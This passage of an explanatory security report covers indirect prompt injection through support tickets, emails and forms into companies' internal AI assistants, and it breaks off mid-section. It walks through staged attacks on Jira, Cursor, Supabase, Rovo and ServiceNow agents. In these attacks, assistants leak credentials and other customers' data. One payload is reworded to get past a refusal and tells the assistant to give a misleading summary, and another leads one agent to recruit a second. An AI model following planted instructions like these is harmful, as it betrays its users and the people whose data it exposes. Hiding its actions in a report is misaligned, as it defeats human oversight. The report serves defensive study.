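# Support tickets, web forms, emails and job applications as prompt injection routes into companies' internal AI assistants

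## How text written by outsiders reaches an employee's AI assistant

An intake channel is any route by which a company accepts text from outsiders, such as a support ticket portal, web enquiry form, shared mailbox or job application page. An internal assistant is an AI tool that works for the company's employees and can read company data, with the permissions of either the employee using it or a service account (a login that belongs to a program). When an employee asks the assistant to summarise a ticket or compare some applicants, it reads text that outsiders wrote. If an outsider has put instructions in that text, the assistant may carry them out using the employee's or service account's permissions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

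### What the model receives

An internal assistant runs on a large language model, a program that takes text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model has no direct access to the company's systems, so ordinary software builds a new input for each request. The input starts with the system instructions, written by the vendor or the company's IT staff, which state the assistant's purpose and list its tools. The employee's request follows, and then any text the software has fetched to help answer it.

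An assistant can fetch text in two ways. In retrieval, software searches a shared index, which stores the company's documents and records for many employees, and copies the passages that look most relevant to the question into the model's input. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, such as one for the text of a ticket, and the surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the input. An AI system that can call tools as well as write text is called an agent. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside data and tools. Atlassian, which makes ticketing and documentation software, describes an MCP client to its customers as the program that requests the data, such as a desktop assistant, and an MCP server as a small program that exposes particular capabilities, such as searching tickets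 or posting comments.

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. Developers mark the parts with role tags, which label text as system instructions, the user's request or tool output, and AI companies train their models to obey the user and to treat tool output only as information. But the model learns this convention in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that it never executes the contents. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models can't be fixed this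 way because they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) likewise says that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well role tags separate user text from tool output inside four open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations, using identical passages wrapped in different role tags, so that it could pick up only the effect of the tag. Then they took text that real users had typed to chatbots and relabelled it as tool output. The probe still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" never more than 20%, which means the models represented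 the text according to how it sounded rather than how it was tagged. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the probe rated the inserted command least user-like, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most user-like.

The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work, so the exact figures may not carry over. If the mechanism does, support desks are particularly at risk, because a customer's ticket is a request and so sounds like a message from the assistant's user, even though the customer isn't one.

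### Typing to a chatbot and writing to its reader

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. They showed that an attacker could steer another person's session, without having access to it, by placing instructions in material that the model was likely to fetch. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on mock applications they had built, using prepared content and no outside victims. At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a prompt meant to break its rules, but it complied when such a prompt arrived inside a web page. Those systems are long out of date, but the definition has held, though the US standards institute NIST also uses the name "agent hijacking".

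Whose access an attacker gets depends on whether they type to the assistant directly or plant text for it to read. During a security exercise, El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, got a company's support assistant to disclose its tool calls and internal documents by asking for its output in a different format. El Yadini typed to the assistant directly and could reach what it could reach. An outsider who writes a ticket for an employee's assistant never sees the assistant and has to guess what tools it has, but the assistant reads the ticket in a session that has the employee's access.

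Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many developers confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to say something its vendor forbids. Developers who make this mistake tend to ignore prompt injection, because they see an embarrassing answer as the vendor's problem.

### One ticket in five steps

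Suppose a manufacturer of laboratory freezers runs a support portal, and someone files a ticket about an alarm that won't stop. Below the description of the fault, the sender has added a paragraph asking any AI assistant that processes the ticket to look up other customers' recent tickets and include their names and contact details in the reply. This paragraph is the payload, the part of a submitted text meant to steer the model.

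1. Submission. The sender fills in the form with the permissions of any member of the public, who may write a ticket and read the answers to it.
2. Storage. The ticketing system saves the text as one record among the company's others. The sender cannot open the neighbouring records, but the whole support team can now open this one. An index may also copy it, perhaps without its provenance, the record of who wrote it and how it came in.
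3. Retrieval or tool call. A support engineer, Dana, asks her assistant to summarise the ticket and answer it. The software fetches the text with Dana's permissions, which cover every customer's tickets. Nothing has gone wrong yet, since Dana is entitled to read it.
4. The model follows the payload. It handles the sender's paragraph as part of the job and issues another tool call, a search through other customers' tickets. The ticketing system checks whether Dana may run that search. She may.
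5. Action. The assistant posts its reply, other customers' details included, using Dana's right to answer tickets. The sender opens the ticket at home and reads them, still with no more permission than any member of the public.

The reply in this story is the exfiltration route, the way stolen data gets back to the attacker. An email could also carry the data, as could a web request for an image whose address contains it. The sender never broke into anything, and each permission check worked as designed.

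Computer security researchers called this problem the "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) on a commercial timesharing system. The operators had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the company's billing records. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for each action.

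Dana's assistant is also a confused deputy, a privileged program acting for someone who lacks the privilege. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would have had to supply a token for the billing file, and had none. This works for a compiler because one line of its code writes the statistics and another writes the debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right authority to each. A language model has no separate lines of code for acting on Dana's words and acting on the sender's, so a programmer can't do the same there. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable", and concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do and abandon uses where the remaining risk is too high.

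### Where the chain can break

Willison's rule of thumb is that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Dana's assistant has all three, because it can access other customers' tickets, reads the sender's text and can post replies. Removing any one of them would prevent the theft. Willison blames MCP for making the combination easy to assemble by accident, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and a single server can hold the whole trifecta. The rule doesn't cover attacks that do damage without sending anything back to the attacker. One test scenario in a red-teaming contest, described below, had the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read so that its user would miss the deadline.

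A company could try to stop the payload at submission by scanning for suspicious phrases, but David C warns against relying on lists of known bad wording because an attacker can rephrase without limit. The wording is also getting harder to spot. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which relies on plausible requests, and less often use a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions.

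The company can restrict the assistant's privileges at the fetching step. David C relays a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. After reading the freezer ticket, the assistant would be able to do only what the sender can do. This would stop the attack, but Dana's assistant could no longer check how a colleague silenced the same alarm for another customer last month, and such checks are a large part of why she has an assistant.

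The model follows the payload only some of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. In 41 simulated scenarios, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant text that would make one of 13 models take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the model's final answer to the user also had to show no sign of the action. The participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

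These conditions favored the attackers, who saw the conversation their text would enter and knew which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single-turn attack, not as the frequency of real attacks. But the rate averages over people of very uneven skill, and successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, which matters because someone who can file tickets for free can make many attempts.

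The tested models date from 2025, and Gray Swan has kept repeating the contest, with a round as late as August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models do seem harder to steer. In June, Willison (2026) credited the developers' training for the failure of some 6,000 attempts to subvert one AI assistant, but he still would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. The gains are also uneven across routes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, failure rates were low when the attack came directly through chat and higher when it came through tools and external content, which is how a ticket arrives.

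Vendors that have fixed prompt injection vulnerabilities have mostly done so by preventing the assistant from sending data out, according to Willison, though the model may still follow the injected instructions. After the security firm Cato Networks demonstrated a ticket attack on Atlassian's Jira Service Management, Willison (2025) recommended that a person confirm any assistant reply visible to an outsider before it is posted. Atlassian likewise advises customers to require human approval before any action that changes data. Under these recommendations, the employee sees a draft reply and decides whether to send it. This protects other customers if the employee reads the draft before approving it, but a company that bought the assistant to save employees time has some reason to doubt that they always will.

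### What sets intake channels apart from web pages

Much of the research on indirect injection concerns web pages, where the page's owner typically writes the injection. Its findings apply only in part to intake channels, where outsiders write all of the text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in the Common Crawl web archive for known injection phrases and, after manual checks, confirmed 12,075 injections. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them on their own pages. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from visitors, for example in comments, and most of the rest were in third-party material such as job postings. The count is probably low, because a search for stock phrases misses payloads that look like ordinary requests. When the team fed pages with injections to 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received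 plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved.

Companies invite outsiders to send them text. A support desk has to accept messages from strangers, whereas a browsing agent can skip a dubious site. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to hope that a search leads the right reader there, and Greshake and colleagues suggested search engine optimisation to improve the chances. A ticket or job application goes straight to the company, where an employee has to read it and may well ask an assistant to read it first. The sender often needs no account, so the company has little to verify beforehand or block afterwards. Support desks also reply to senders, and those replies may give an attacker a way to extract data.

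When the form arrives, the company knows for certain that an outsider wrote the text, which is an advantage over the operator of a browsing agent. Dana's assistant can use that fact only if the systems between the form and the model pass it along.

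## Support tickets read by an employee's connected assistant

In the summer of 2025, three companies that sell security products or services published attacks in which a support ticket steered an assistant that an employee had connected to company systems. Cato Networks attacked a help desk that ran on Atlassian's software, General Analysis attacked a support database on Supabase, and Zenity attacked the code editor Cursor. The companies staged these attacks, and there were no real victims. Each attack began when an employee asked the assistant about a ticket, which is what people connect such assistants for.

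### Cato: a ticket in Jira Service Management

In May 2025, Atlassian launched an MCP server that lets assistants such as Claude search and change a company's records in Jira, Atlassian's ticketing system, and Confluence, its documentation system. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published a month later, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) described an attack on the server that they called "Living off AI". They work for Cato Networks, which sells network security.

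Their attacker was an outside user of Jira Service Management, which companies use to run help desks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes this user as anonymous. The attacker filed a ticket containing a payload, and a support engineer later processed the ticket with an assistant connected through Atlassian's MCP server. The assistant followed the payload's instructions with the engineer's permissions, fetching internal data from Jira Service Management and writing it into the ticket, where the attacker could read it. The attacker never connected to the MCP server and had no more access than the sender of Dana's freezer ticket.

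Waizel and colleagues recorded the attack on video but give no success rate. They add that a bot or an automated integration could replace the engineer. A payload could also alter internal records without sending anything out.

To see how many companies an attacker could reach this way, Waizel and colleagues searched Google for Atlassian service-desk pages with "portal" in the address and found many companies' help-desk portals. The search can't show which of these companies have connected an assistant to their tickets, so the number of portals is at best an upper limit on the number of targets.

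Waizel and colleagues also describe a more dramatic attack, which they did not demonstrate. An attacker takes over the email account of a business partner who is allowed to file enhancement requests, and files one whose payload tells the assistant to comment on every open Jira issue with a link to a fake Confluence page. A product manager triggers the payload by answering the request with an automatic template. The next day a test engineer follows the link, and malware infects the engineer's machine. The first half is plausible, because it is the demonstrated attack with a different instruction in the ticket. The malware infection would need a further weakness, since opening a web page doesn't ordinarily install software, and they don't explain how this page would.

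Atlassian has publicly addressed the general problem in a note to customers about MCP, where it lists prompt injection as a risk and concedes that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions". But it calls connecting an assistant "a customer-elected action" and leaves it to customers to grant minimal access, vet their tools and log what the AI does. The note does not mention Cato or announce any change to the product. In a short commentary on Cato's post, Willison (2025) could not tell whether Atlassian had responded with a fix. He also found it hard to see what a fix would be, because he considers any connector that combines the lethal trifecta "insecure by design".

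Cato advises blocking MCP calls that create, add or edit records, or raising an alert when one occurs, and it sells a product that does this. Blocking these calls would have stopped the theft, since the assistant had to add text to the ticket, but it would also stop the assistant from answering tickets.

### Zenity: a ticket that reaches a developer's machine

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can read a developer's files, change them and make web requests. Developers connect it to Jira so that it can look up the bugs they have to fix. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack in which a Jira ticket made Cursor search for credentials, the secret strings that programs use to log in to other services. What Cursor could reach depended on the developer's permissions on their own computer, and very little on Jira's access settings.

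Outsiders' text can end up in a company's Jira even if they have no access to it. Many companies handle customer support in a separate system such as Zendesk, which turns emails to the support address into tickets, and they automatically copy those tickets into Jira so that developers can deal with reported bugs. An attacker then needs only an email account and the support address. By the time a developer sees the attacker's text, it is in an internal system among tickets that colleagues wrote. Some companies also copy Jira comments back to Zendesk, in which case the attacker can receive data by email through the same connection.

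Zenity's first ticket openly asked for the API keys (passwords for programs) in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code. When the developer asked Cursor for help with the ticket, it refused on the grounds that the request went against good security practice. The next ticket instead gave the keys an innocent name and described what they look like. Cursor found a login token in the repository and sent it out. According to Zenity Labs, Cursor could do this either by posting the token as a comment on the ticket or by requesting a page from the attacker's website with the token written into the address.

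According to Willison (2025), in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, the payload in the successful ticket was encoded and disguised as an error value from the program, and Cursor decoded it without being asked. The payload also included instructions to report only that Cursor had fixed a timeout and to leave out technical details, so a developer who read the summary would have had no reason to look further. Willison says the attack works "at least some of the time", and Zenity Labs gives no success rate.

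A second test targeted files outside the repository. Zenity's researcher put dummy Amazon cloud credentials in the standard folder on the test machine and turned on a Cursor setting called External-File Protection, which did not prevent Cursor from reading external files. Cursor rejected several tickets on security grounds before one worked, again an encoded request that looked like troubleshooting. Cursor found the credentials and prepared a web request containing them, but the request needed approval because the researcher had turned off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor acts without asking. Zenity Labs says the credentials would have been sent automatically with auto-run on, which is likely, given that the login token was.

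Zenity reported the problem on 27 June 2025. Three days later, the Cursor team replied that it was "a known issue" and that MCP servers connected to untrusted data "present a serious risk to users". The team advised users to review every server before installing it and to use only those that access trusted content. It also recommended an ignore file, which lists repository files that Cursor should leave alone.

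Willison reads this as advice to cut off the untrusted content, which he considers difficult because an attacker has so many ways to get text in front of a model. For a company that copies support emails into Jira, Cursor's advice amounts to disconnecting Jira, since the server may be sound but the tickets it delivers come from strangers. The ignore file helps protect secrets in the repository, though Zenity Labs regards it as a best effort, and the Cursor team did not offer it as protection for files elsewhere on the machine. Zenity's recommendations include turning auto-run off by default, limiting which commands may run without approval, and buying a tool that detects risky agent behaviour, which Zenity sells.

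### General Analysis: a support message in a Supabase database

Supabase provides databases that developers build applications on, and its MCP server lets coding assistants query those databases. In July 2025, General Analysis, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, described its attack using the example of a support desk that stored its tickets and messages in a Supabase database.

The database used row-level security, which limits the rows of a table that each kind of user may read or change. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a post by a firm that sells access controls, describes the three roles. A customer on the public support form could only create a ticket and add messages to it. A human support agent could read and answer tickets but could not open sensitive tables. The developer used Cursor with a service key, which bypasses row-level security and allows any command on any table.

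*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that began when a developer asked Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One customer message contained instructions for the assistant to read a table of integration tokens (credentials for connecting to other services) and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The service key allowed the assistant to do both, and the attacker then only had to open the ticket to read the tokens.

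The support agent, whose job is to read tickets, could not have leaked the tokens under these rules. If Cursor had run with the agent's role, it might still have followed the message's instructions, but the database would have blocked access to the table. The tokens leaked because someone read a stranger's message through an account meant for administering the whole database.

Supabase replied at length in September 2025 in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*. It said that it knew of no reported customer data leak through MCP, and that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which the database still fully enforces. This is compatible with the published attack because, as Supabase grants in the same passage, the server had been running at a higher privilege, and the database's rules, correctly applied, let the service key through.

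Supabase describes a read-only mode that prevents the assistant from writing to the database, and other settings that confine it to one project or to selected groups of tools. The server also wraps query results in a warning to the model not to follow any commands they contain. Supabase tested this wrapping on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It acknowledges under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong" that the warnings and classifiers "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

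Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode when General Analysis published, and that this mode stops the attacker from getting data out because the assistant can no longer write a message into the ticket. This holds only if the assistant can't send data out by means other than the database. Cursor can also make web requests, as Zenity's attack showed a few weeks later, so a payload could instruct it to send the tokens that way. Supabase says that prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode.

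The firmest advice in Supabase's statement is never to connect an AI agent to production data (the live records of real customers) and to use test copies or anonymised data instead. For companies that run the whole system themselves, Supabase suggests separating the model that reads untrusted text from the one that acts. But it also admits that many of its users build alone with AI tools, have no security team or test copy, and work directly on the live database. A test copy also wouldn't contain that morning's tickets, which a developer may want to see.

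Supabase has since added a hosted MCP server and asks users to read its security advice before setting it up. The server can now pause for confirmation before running destructive database commands. In its documentation, Supabase tells users to treat these confirmations as "a guardrail, not a guarantee of human review", because some assistants can answer them automatically.

### What the attacker has to know

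The researchers chose the systems they attacked, so they knew which assistant would read the ticket and what it could reach. A real attacker would have to guess both, though Cato's attack requires the least guessing. Atlassian's server offers its tools to customers generally, so an attacker could write a single payload instructing the assistant to retrieve other people's tickets, then file it at every portal they could find through a search. The attack would fail wherever nobody had connected an assistant, but filing a ticket takes almost no effort.

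Zenity's tickets were nearly as general, because an attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's files. The login tokens they targeted tend to start with the same few characters whichever company issues them, and Amazon's tools keep credentials in a standard folder. The attacker can't be sure whether the ticket will reach a developer who opens it in Cursor or a support agent who reads it without an AI assistant. If a person does read it, the encoding helps the attacker, because a long meaningless string looks normal in a bug report.

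The Supabase payload named a particular table, and an outsider would not usually know what a company calls its tables. A payload could tell the assistant to list the tables first, which the service key allows, but with each extra step the assistant may refuse or the developer may notice. The attacker would also have to guess that a developer reads customer tickets through a privileged database connection. This attack seems the hardest to carry out without inside knowledge, but it would probably yield the most, since the service key gives access to everything in the database.

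### Whether a confirmation prompt would stop the attack

Each attack ends with a tool call that sends data somewhere the attacker can read it. A person who examined that call and refused it would stop the theft. In Zenity's test with the Amazon credentials, the approval step held the data back. Supabase says most MCP clients, including Cursor, ask the user to approve each call, and recommends keeping that setting on.

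People tire of manual approval and turn it off. Zenity Labs, a security firm, calls auto-run a common configuration because "approving every tool call is exhausting". Supabase, a vendor that argues for manual approval, says user fatigue "will happen" and also warns users to make sure that no part of a request is hidden off screen. The two companies have opposite interests in how bad the problem looks, but they agree that approval wears people down.

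Some of these calls would also be easier to catch than others. A developer who had asked for a list of tickets might well question a database command that reads a table of tokens. Cato's support engineer would easily notice data from other tickets in the draft reply if they read all of it. Zenity's request looked more innocent, because the developer was troubleshooting a fault and the request was to open what purported to be a page of debugging information. The page's address contained a long string, but so do many legitimate addresses.

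An approval rule meant to prevent data theft also has to cover every call that can send data out, including calls that appear only to read it. Atlassian's note recommends approval before "any action that changes data or state". That covers the comment in Cato's attack but not Zenity's second route, because opening a web address changes nothing in Jira. Supabase's confirmation for destructive commands has a similar gap, because the General Analysis attack only read one table and added a message to another. Agents that process tickets unattended, such as ServiceNow's, may have nobody present to approve anything.

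### Connector, assistant or configuration

The vendors assign responsibility differently. Atlassian says that customers choose to connect assistants. The Cursor team points to MCP servers that handle untrusted data, and Supabase says the weakness is "not an MCP-specific vulnerability" but follows from how language models use tools. Cato also says its attack concerns a pattern rather than a particular vendor. Each position has some merit, since a model that could reliably distinguish a ticket's content from an instruction would have defeated all three attacks, and none of these companies knows how to build one.

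The cases differ in who could have blocked another step of the attack. In Cato's attack, Atlassian's server read the stranger's ticket, reached the internal data and posted the reply, so the connector alone supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The engineer misconfigured nothing. Atlassian could have required a separate permission for posting replies that outsiders can see, or made the server refuse to post one in a session that had read other customers' records. Customers could get such protection only by giving up the connector or much of its use.

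In Zenity's attack, the Jira connector did little more than deliver the ticket. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) points out that the tools that read the developer's files and made the web request were Cursor's own. This weakens Cursor's case against connectors, because a developer could follow the advice to review each MCP server and still overlook two of the three parts the attack needed. Snyk, which sells security software for developers, has a free scanner that looks for dangerous combinations of tools. It would previously have missed this one because it examined only the MCP servers that users had added. The setting that failed to protect external files is also Cursor's. The developer's company contributed by copying outsiders' emails into Jira and perhaps by allowing auto-run.

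The Supabase attack depended most on configuration. Someone had to connect Cursor to live data with a key that ignores row-level security, and leave write access enabled against the documentation's advice. I think Supabase is still partly to blame, based on its own evidence.

### Atlassian's current settings

Atlassian now gives administrators far more control over its MCP server than it described in its note to customers. Atlassian says that, by default, a company's users can connect assistants from a list of approved AI partners, such as Claude and ChatGPT, and that each assistant gets the permissions of the user who connects it. Administrators can block the whole list but not individual partners on it.

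Administrators can also allow or block reading, writing and searching for each Atlassian application. Atlassian says that blocking takes effect immediately, and that allowing a type of access also allows it for tools Atlassian adds later, without a new review. Cloud customers who pay for Atlassian's Guard product can set a separate data security policy that stops assistants from reading chosen Jira tickets or Confluence pages, even those the user can open. Atlassian also describes settings that restrict which network addresses users can connect from and which outside Atlassian sites assistants can read.

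| Setting | Effect on an attack like Cato's |
|---|---|
| List of approved AI tools | None if the engineer uses an approved tool |
| Permitted network addresses | None, since the engineer connects from a permitted place |
| Policy on outside Atlassian sites | None, since the ticket is on the company's own site |
| Write permission | Blocking it for Jira stops the reply that carries the data, along with every legitimate reply |
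| Data security policy | Stops the attack if it covers either the customer tickets or the data the payload asks for |

The data security policy is the most precise of these, because a company could let assistants read customer tickets while keeping them away from its confidential projects. But it does not apply to assistants that log in with an API token, the method Atlassian suggests for automated tools, or to third-party MCP servers, which are common among developers. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes one, mcp-atlassian, as the most popular of several open-source alternatives, with more than 40 tools for working in Jira and Confluence.

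None of the settings depends on who wrote a ticket. An administrator can block assistants from writing to Jira, but the documentation describes no way to block them only after they have read something from an outsider. Such a rule would have stopped Cato's attack with the least disruption to ordinary work.

### Rovo, a year later

The closest later case concerns Rovo, Atlassian's own assistant, which works inside Jira and Confluence without an external connector. For *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (August 2026), PromptArmor, a firm that monitors its clients' AI suppliers for security flaws, had a user upload a document with hidden instructions and ask Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence with the user's permissions, added what it found to a URL on the attacker's website, and opened it without asking for approval. The attacker then read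 the data in the website's logs. When the user reopened the chat, it showed only some suggested ticket updates.

The payload arrived in an uploaded file, and PromptArmor does not report a test with a ticket. It names support tickets as another possible source and says the attack does not depend on where the injection comes from. That seems reasonable, since Rovo also reads tickets, but Rovo might be more likely to follow instructions in a file its user has just supplied than in one ticket among hundreds.

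PromptArmor also found that the attack could still send data out after an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left the tool that opens web addresses, and nothing checked whether Rovo had composed the address itself. The Hacker News (2026) notes that PromptArmor's report is the only source for this bypass. It also objects to the label "zero-click", because the victim still has to give Rovo the poisoned content and make a request. The same objection applies to Zenity's use of the term for an attack that starts when a developer asks about a ticket.

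Rovo is on by default for customers on Atlassian's paid Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. In April 2026, Colon, a volunteer "community champion" on Atlassian's customer forum, wrote in *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* that it could not, because Rovo handles hidden instructions "as data—not commands". PromptArmor reported its attack to Atlassian in May. It received a case number two days later and, by its account, heard nothing more despite sending two reminders. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of 8 August, and neither it nor PromptArmor knew of any real-world use of the attack.

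Atlassian did fix a different flaw in Rovo that summer. A researcher had found that a link could open Rovo with an attacker's instructions already typed in, and that Rovo would carry them out after one click. Bugcrowd's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* (2026) records that Atlassian received the report in November 2025, paid $6,000 for it in January and fixed the flaw in July. Atlassian could stop links from submitting instructions without losing much, but it can't stop Rovo from reading tickets, so any fix for prompt injection through tickets has to limit what Rovo may do after reading them.

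## Support tickets handled by agents that run unattended

The Jira and Supabase attacks began only when an employee asked an assistant about a ticket. A help desk can also have an agent process every ticket on arrival, for example to classify it, summarise it or route it to the right team. The ticket's sender then decides when the agent runs, and perhaps no employee sees what it does.

ServiceNow makes software for help desks and other internal services, and sells AI agents for it under the name Now Assist. ServiceNow's *Add a trigger to an AI agent* explains how administrators can start an agent automatically. They pick a table of records, such as incidents (tickets that report a fault), and set at least one condition, and the agent runs when a record meets it. In *Triggers for AI Agents* (2025), on ServiceNow's forum, one customer described a plan for such an agent, which would read each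 new incident in one queue, look for similar incidents and help articles, and add a note with possible solutions.

ServiceNow's IT support agents don't run unattended by default. According to ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management*, a customer has to copy the workflow and then activate the copy, its agents and its trigger.

An agent that runs unattended makes repeated attempts much easier. The sender of the freezer ticket had to hope that Dana would ask her assistant about it, but an agent with a trigger reads every ticket that meets the condition. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model. If each ticket had that chance independently, 200 tickets would give the sender a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and somebody might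 notice 200 strange tickets, but a low success rate per ticket is less reassuring when the agent reads them all.

The agent's output goes to a chat panel, and the administrator decides whether anyone gets a notification. ServiceNow's *Configuring Now Assist AI agents* distinguishes interactive agents, which ask a person for information when a step fails, from non-interactive ones, which adjust their prompts without asking for help and then display a result or an error.

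### Choosing an identity for the agent

Dana's assistant used Dana's permissions, but when nobody starts the task, an administrator has to decide whose permissions the agent gets. ServiceNow's *Create an agentic workflow* lists the choices for a triggered workflow: the ticket's caller (the person who reported the problem), another user named in the record, or a user chosen by a script.

Running the agent with the caller's permissions follows the principle David C relayed, and it limits a payload to the records its sender can already open. But the forum customer's agent needed to read other people's incidents for comparison, and it could not do that with the caller's permissions. The customer asked how to run the agent as a system user instead. If that system user can read every incident, the sender gets the same access as through Dana's assistant, and nobody is there to notice an odd reply.

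Administrators can also give an agent a fixed account of its own, which ServiceNow calls an AI user. ServiceNow says workflows very rarely need one, and warns that letting members of the public invoke an AI user gives them elevated access to data.

### How one ServiceNow agent recruits another

In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for cloud software, published an attack in which a ticket made one ServiceNow agent call on another. Aaron Costello, then its head of security research, called this second-order prompt injection. In this form of indirect prompt injection, the agent that reads a stored record gets other agents to help. An administrator set off the payload in his test, so the attack did not run unattended, but an agent that starts on a trigger and can call on others would be open to the same kind of payload.

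Now Assist agents can get help from agents that nobody assigned to the task. A background component called the AiA ReAct Engine manages the task and delegates parts of it. If the task requires another agent, a second component, the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable one. The search succeeds only if the language model supports agent discovery, the agents belong to the same team and the helper is marked as discoverable. When Costello wrote, all three conditions were met by default. Both models that customers could choose as the default for chat supported discovery, and ServiceNow automatically put agents published to the same chat channel in one team and marked them as discoverable. According to Costello, most users and even administrators don't know that the two components exist.

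Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorises incidents and can read them, while the other manages records and can read, create and update many kinds of ticket. He then created an account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket. In the description, he told any agent reading the ticket to copy another ticket's description into this one before continuing, and to find other agents if it couldn't do that alone.

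When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, that agent recruited the second. The other ticket's description ended up in the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In further tests, Costello got agents to give the attacker's account the administrator role and, on a system set up to send email, to email data out. He gives no success rates.

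The recruited agent had more tools than the first, but by default it had the same permissions, because both ran as the administrator who had started the chat. The administrator's account had access to the other ticket, so the recruited agent could use its tools to copy it. A company that gives its ticket-reading agent very few tools may therefore be less safe than it thinks, since that agent can have any other agent on its team use its tools.

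An unattended run would use the identity chosen for the trigger instead of the administrator's. If that identity were the caller's, the copying would normally fail, because the caller can't open the other ticket. But ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that each agent has its own identity setting, and that an agent running as an AI user with elevated roles works even when someone with lower privileges invokes it. If a helper were set up this way and the caller were allowed to invoke it, the payload could reach beyond the caller's permissions.

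### Settings that limit recruitment

AppOmni advises customers to run tools that change records or send email in supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action first. Costello says the attack succeeds only when tools run autonomously. But supervising a triggered agent requires an employee to review work that the trigger was meant to automate. A separate property can also make supervised tools run autonomously. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* gives its default value as false, so this override affects a company only if someone has changed the setting.

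Splitting agents into small teams has fewer drawbacks. An agent that categorises tickets doesn't normally need to call one that edits arbitrary records or sends email, and the Orchestrator can't connect them if they are on different teams. Costello acknowledges that some risk remains, because a payload can still misuse whatever the team can do. For instance, a sender might get a ticket marked urgent, but could not have another customer's ticket copied into it.

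ServiceNow offers role filtering, which limits which roles an agent inherits from the user who invokes it. In Costello's test, this could have stopped the agents from granting the administrator role. It would have done less to prevent the copying, because an agent that manages tickets needs access to them. Access control lists would not have helped, because they determine who may invoke an agent, and the administrator was allowed to do so. ServiceNow says the assumption that these lists govern what the agent does is a common source of confusion.

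To stop runaway agents, ServiceNow also aborts further runs by default when matching runs have updated the same record five times within 15 minutes. This limit catches loops, whereas Costello's attack had to read one ticket and write to another.

### Whether recruitment should be opt-in

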